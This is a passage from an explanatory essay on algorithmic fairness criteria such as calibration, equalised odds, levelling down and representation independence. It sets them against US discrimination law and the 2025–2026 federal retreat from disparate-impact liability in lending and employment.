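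Viganò and colleagues reply that a bank cannot learn an applicant's probability of repaying a loan the way one learns a coin's probability of landing heads. A coin can be tossed many times, but a bank cannot watch one applicant take out the same loan repeatedly, so it has to rely on what similar people did. They argue that this fails to treat the applicant as an individual, which is wrong unless something outweighs it. In their example, a car insurer commits this wrong if it bases a driver's premium partly on the accidents of other drivers of the same age, but not if it uses only the driver's own record.

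Preventing a serious harm could outweigh the wrong. Viganò and colleagues suggest that it might do so only if the harm from mistaken predictions is also proportionate across groups, and that equalised odds might be what makes it proportionate. They claim to have shown only that Hedden's coin example does not rule out equalised odds, not that it is the right condition.

A second version of Hedden's example makes this reply less convincing. It uses any algorithm whose scores match people's real chances of defaulting on a loan, including one trained on other borrowers, and assigns the applicants to the two rooms at random. The algorithm may again violate the criteria, but it is hard to see how it would be unfair to anyone because of their room. A critic can still answer that errors matter more when they fall unevenly between races or sexes, because race and sex, unlike rooms, have a history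 of oppression. Hedden recognises this difference but regards it as irrelevant to whether the criteria are necessary for fairness in general. The remaining disagreement is about whether a criterion could be necessary only for socially important groups.

Hedden's preference for calibration can require a model to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B. If a model must either give up calibration or use group membership, Hedden is inclined to let it use group membership. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject representation independence in diagnosis, where a patient's sex can change what a symptom indicates.

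Other philosophers doubt that calibration has a special status. Its supporters often say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" in every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants in group 1 with a score of 0.7 repay, so the score is calibrated for that group. If 50 of the 100 own their homes and 45 of those owners repay, only 25 of the 50 renters do, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 50% repayment rate for renters in group 1. Nothing in the definition of calibration requires comparing a renter with group 1 as a whole rather than with other renters. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. Hu argues that the same problem affects other group criteria when people use them to support claims about individuals.

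Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, take the more moderate position that fairness may require calibration in some cases and not in others. That seems right for the two cases here. A doctor weighing the risks of an operation needs a probability that is accurate for the patient, while a refused applicant receives only a decision and has more reason to care about error rates.

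Hedden also distinguishes unfair predictions from unfair decisions. If a fair prediction leads to an unjust distribution, the best remedy may be to change the decision or the conditions in society. In Hedden's analogy, if a city's charge to reduce traffic is hard on poor drivers, the city can keep the charge and cut their income tax. One remedy Hedden suggests for a lender is to keep the same risk scores but use a different threshold for each group. In the United States, it can be illegal for employers to use different thresholds in this way.

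### Levelling down

Parikh and colleagues warn of levelling down, in which a method reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off. They cite Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), who call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" in their paper's title.

Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease in group 0 and 70% in group 1. A hospital that cannot improve the test for group 1 can equalise the rates by discarding some of the correct positive results in group 0. It then misses 20 more of every 100 sick patients in group 0, without helping anyone in group 1. This counts as an improvement if equality is the only goal, even though it plainly makes patient care worse.

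Levelling down is sometimes easier to defend in lending, because a bank with a fixed number of loans can give a loan it denies one applicant to another, possibly in the disadvantaged group. But the lender in the earlier example, which reversed a random quarter of its decisions in group 0, helped no one in group 1 and treated applicants with identical scores in the same group differently. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) discusses the morality of randomised thresholds separately from that of group-specific thresholds. The distinction matters here because a refused applicant might accept a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group as redress, but a lottery that helps no one in that group is much harder to justify.

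Equalised odds does not require levelling down, because the hospital could also improve detection in group 1 by collecting better data. One can therefore defend the criterion as a way to measure where a model needs work, without accepting it as a constraint that must be satisfied whatever the harm. This defence is weaker for a representation, because a user who receives only codes from which the producer has removed signs of disease cannot restore them, whereas a hospital that discards test results can stop doing so. Parikh and colleagues regard marginal independence as worse than ordinary levelling down, because it reduces accuracy and also conflicts with other fairness criteria that people often want.

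### Similar people with different codes

Representation independence can require treating similar people differently, although many people support it because they want similar people to be treated similarly. The flow encoder described earlier, which measures income relative to a person's own group, gives someone who earns $48,000 the code −0.2 in group 0 and the code 1 in group 1. If a bank approves everyone with a code above 0.5, it refuses the applicant from group 0 and approves the one from group 1. The bank applies a single threshold and cannot see anyone's group, but that threshold corresponds to an income of $55,000 in group 0 and $44,000 in group 1.

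The process reason for Z ⟂ A needs qualification because the encoder itself uses group membership to prevent the bank from using it. Someone who objects to any use of race will therefore object to this encoder, though someone who fears only what lenders might do may find it acceptable.

Under counterfactual fairness, which Parikh and colleagues attribute to Kusner and colleagues (2017), a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. This criterion permits unequal approval rates, so a lender who requires an income of $50,000 from every applicant can satisfy it even if one group earns less on average.

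Whether that lender satisfies it depends on what else would have been different. If only the group changes and income stays at $48,000, the single threshold passes and the flow encoder fails. But suppose employers underpay group 1, and the person who earns $48,000 there would have earned $60,000 in group 0. The lender with the $50,000 threshold refuses this person in group 1 but would have approved them in group 0, so the single threshold fails. The flow encoder passes because it gives the person the code 1 in both cases.

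The data on income and group membership can be identical in the two cases. Kilbertus uses a similar example, in which two causal models generate the same data but lead to different judgements about fairness, to argue that purely statistical criteria are limited. The argument applies equally to criteria for representations and for predictions. Causal criteria are limited too, because a model that seems counterfactually fair may not be if the assumed causes are wrong or an important one is missing. Kilbertus has developed tools to measure how quickly the guarantee of fairness weakens as the causal model departs from the truth.

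In diagnosis, giving different codes to people with the same measurement can be medically appropriate. For example, the earlier encoder that corrects a blood marker for a natural difference between the groups gives the same code to patients with the same risk. The objection is therefore strongest when people with the same need or risk get different codes, as when an encoder marks mild cases in one group "urgent" to match the number of severe cases in the other.

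A different approach builds similarity into the criteria. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, uses matching, which compares people in one group with similar people in another. Beigang argues that matching can modify equalised odds and predictive parity (equal repayment rates among approved applicants) so that they no longer conflict. The result depends on which features the matching uses, so someone must still decide who counts as similar.

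### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. Demographic parity is closely related to disparate impact, while a rule against acting on group membership is closer to disparate treatment.

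The doctrines can conflict, because an organisation may have to take account of race to reduce a difference between races. Congress limited one way of doing this in 1991, when it amended Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. As Lohaus and colleagues explain, the amendment bans employers from using "different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if the purpose is affirmative action, but it doesn't cover loans or diagnoses.

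Lohaus and colleagues argue that some networks trained for parity do what this amendment forbids. They point out that a decision-maker can discriminate by inferring race as well as by asking for it. In the 1999 Supreme Court case Hunt v. Cromartie, for example, the plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. The researchers regard their own two-headed network, which changes the cutoff according to inferred sex, as a clear case of disparate treatment.

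Finally, Lohaus and colleagues consider networks trained with a parity penalty, whose designers may not know how they work. Courts accept indirect evidence of intent, such as systematically better treatment of employees who differ from the plaintiff only in the protected characteristic. Lohaus and colleagues found that some of these networks make nearly the same decisions as the two-headed network, and they conclude that the same evidence would count against both.

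This argument depends on who counts as similar. Lohaus and colleagues compare people who receive the same score from a network trained without a fairness constraint. A defendant could reply that the network learned from biased records, so people with equal scores are not in the same position. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence only in very narrow circumstances. The defence relies on the same distrust of recorded outcomes that supports parity on moral grounds.

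Legal scholars disagree about which ways of making a system fair are lawful. Lohaus and colleagues summarise three positions. Kroll and co-authors argue that building non-discrimination into the initial design is safer than adjusting scores afterwards. Hellman argues that using a protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be lawful, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Bent argues that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the designer uses the data only in training. Lohaus and colleagues themselves think the answer depends on the system, and that many constraints, especially those that equalise errors, need not amount to disparate treatment.

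They do not expect their finding to extend to methods that remove group information from the representation. Such a method prevents a user from applying different cutoffs to groups, but the encoder itself can still have that effect. An employer that used the flow encoder on test scores would in effect apply a different cutoff to each group, and the 1991 ban would be an obvious objection. An encoder that uses A only in training is easier to defend on Kroll's view, but Bent's argument would apply to it too.

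According to Lohaus and colleagues, European Union law gives organisations more latitude than United States law to correct indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact. A company could therefore have a better defence in the EU for a model that takes account of sex to reduce a gap, though some such corrections may still be unlawful.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.)

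For lending, the main step was a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit. The CFPB published it on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule amends Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency holds for the first time that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* adds that the rule restricts special credit programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

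The Transportation Department also announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on disparate impact in hiring. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The experiments by Lohaus and colleagues give this argument some support for image classifiers trained to satisfy parity, but a company can also reduce a gap between racial groups by dropping an irrelevant requirement,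 without making decisions based on race.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued to challenge the rule, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. A lender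 that ignores differences in approval rates may therefore still face legal risk.

As summarised, none of these measures limits what a representation may contain. The CFPB's summary, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. Both American doctrines concern how an organisation treats people and what effects its practices have. The fact that a lender's codes reveal race does not by itself mean that the lender has treated anyone differently or approved fewer people from one group. A successful probe could help a plaintiff show that the lender's model was able to infer race, but the plaintiff would still need evidence about the lender's decisions.
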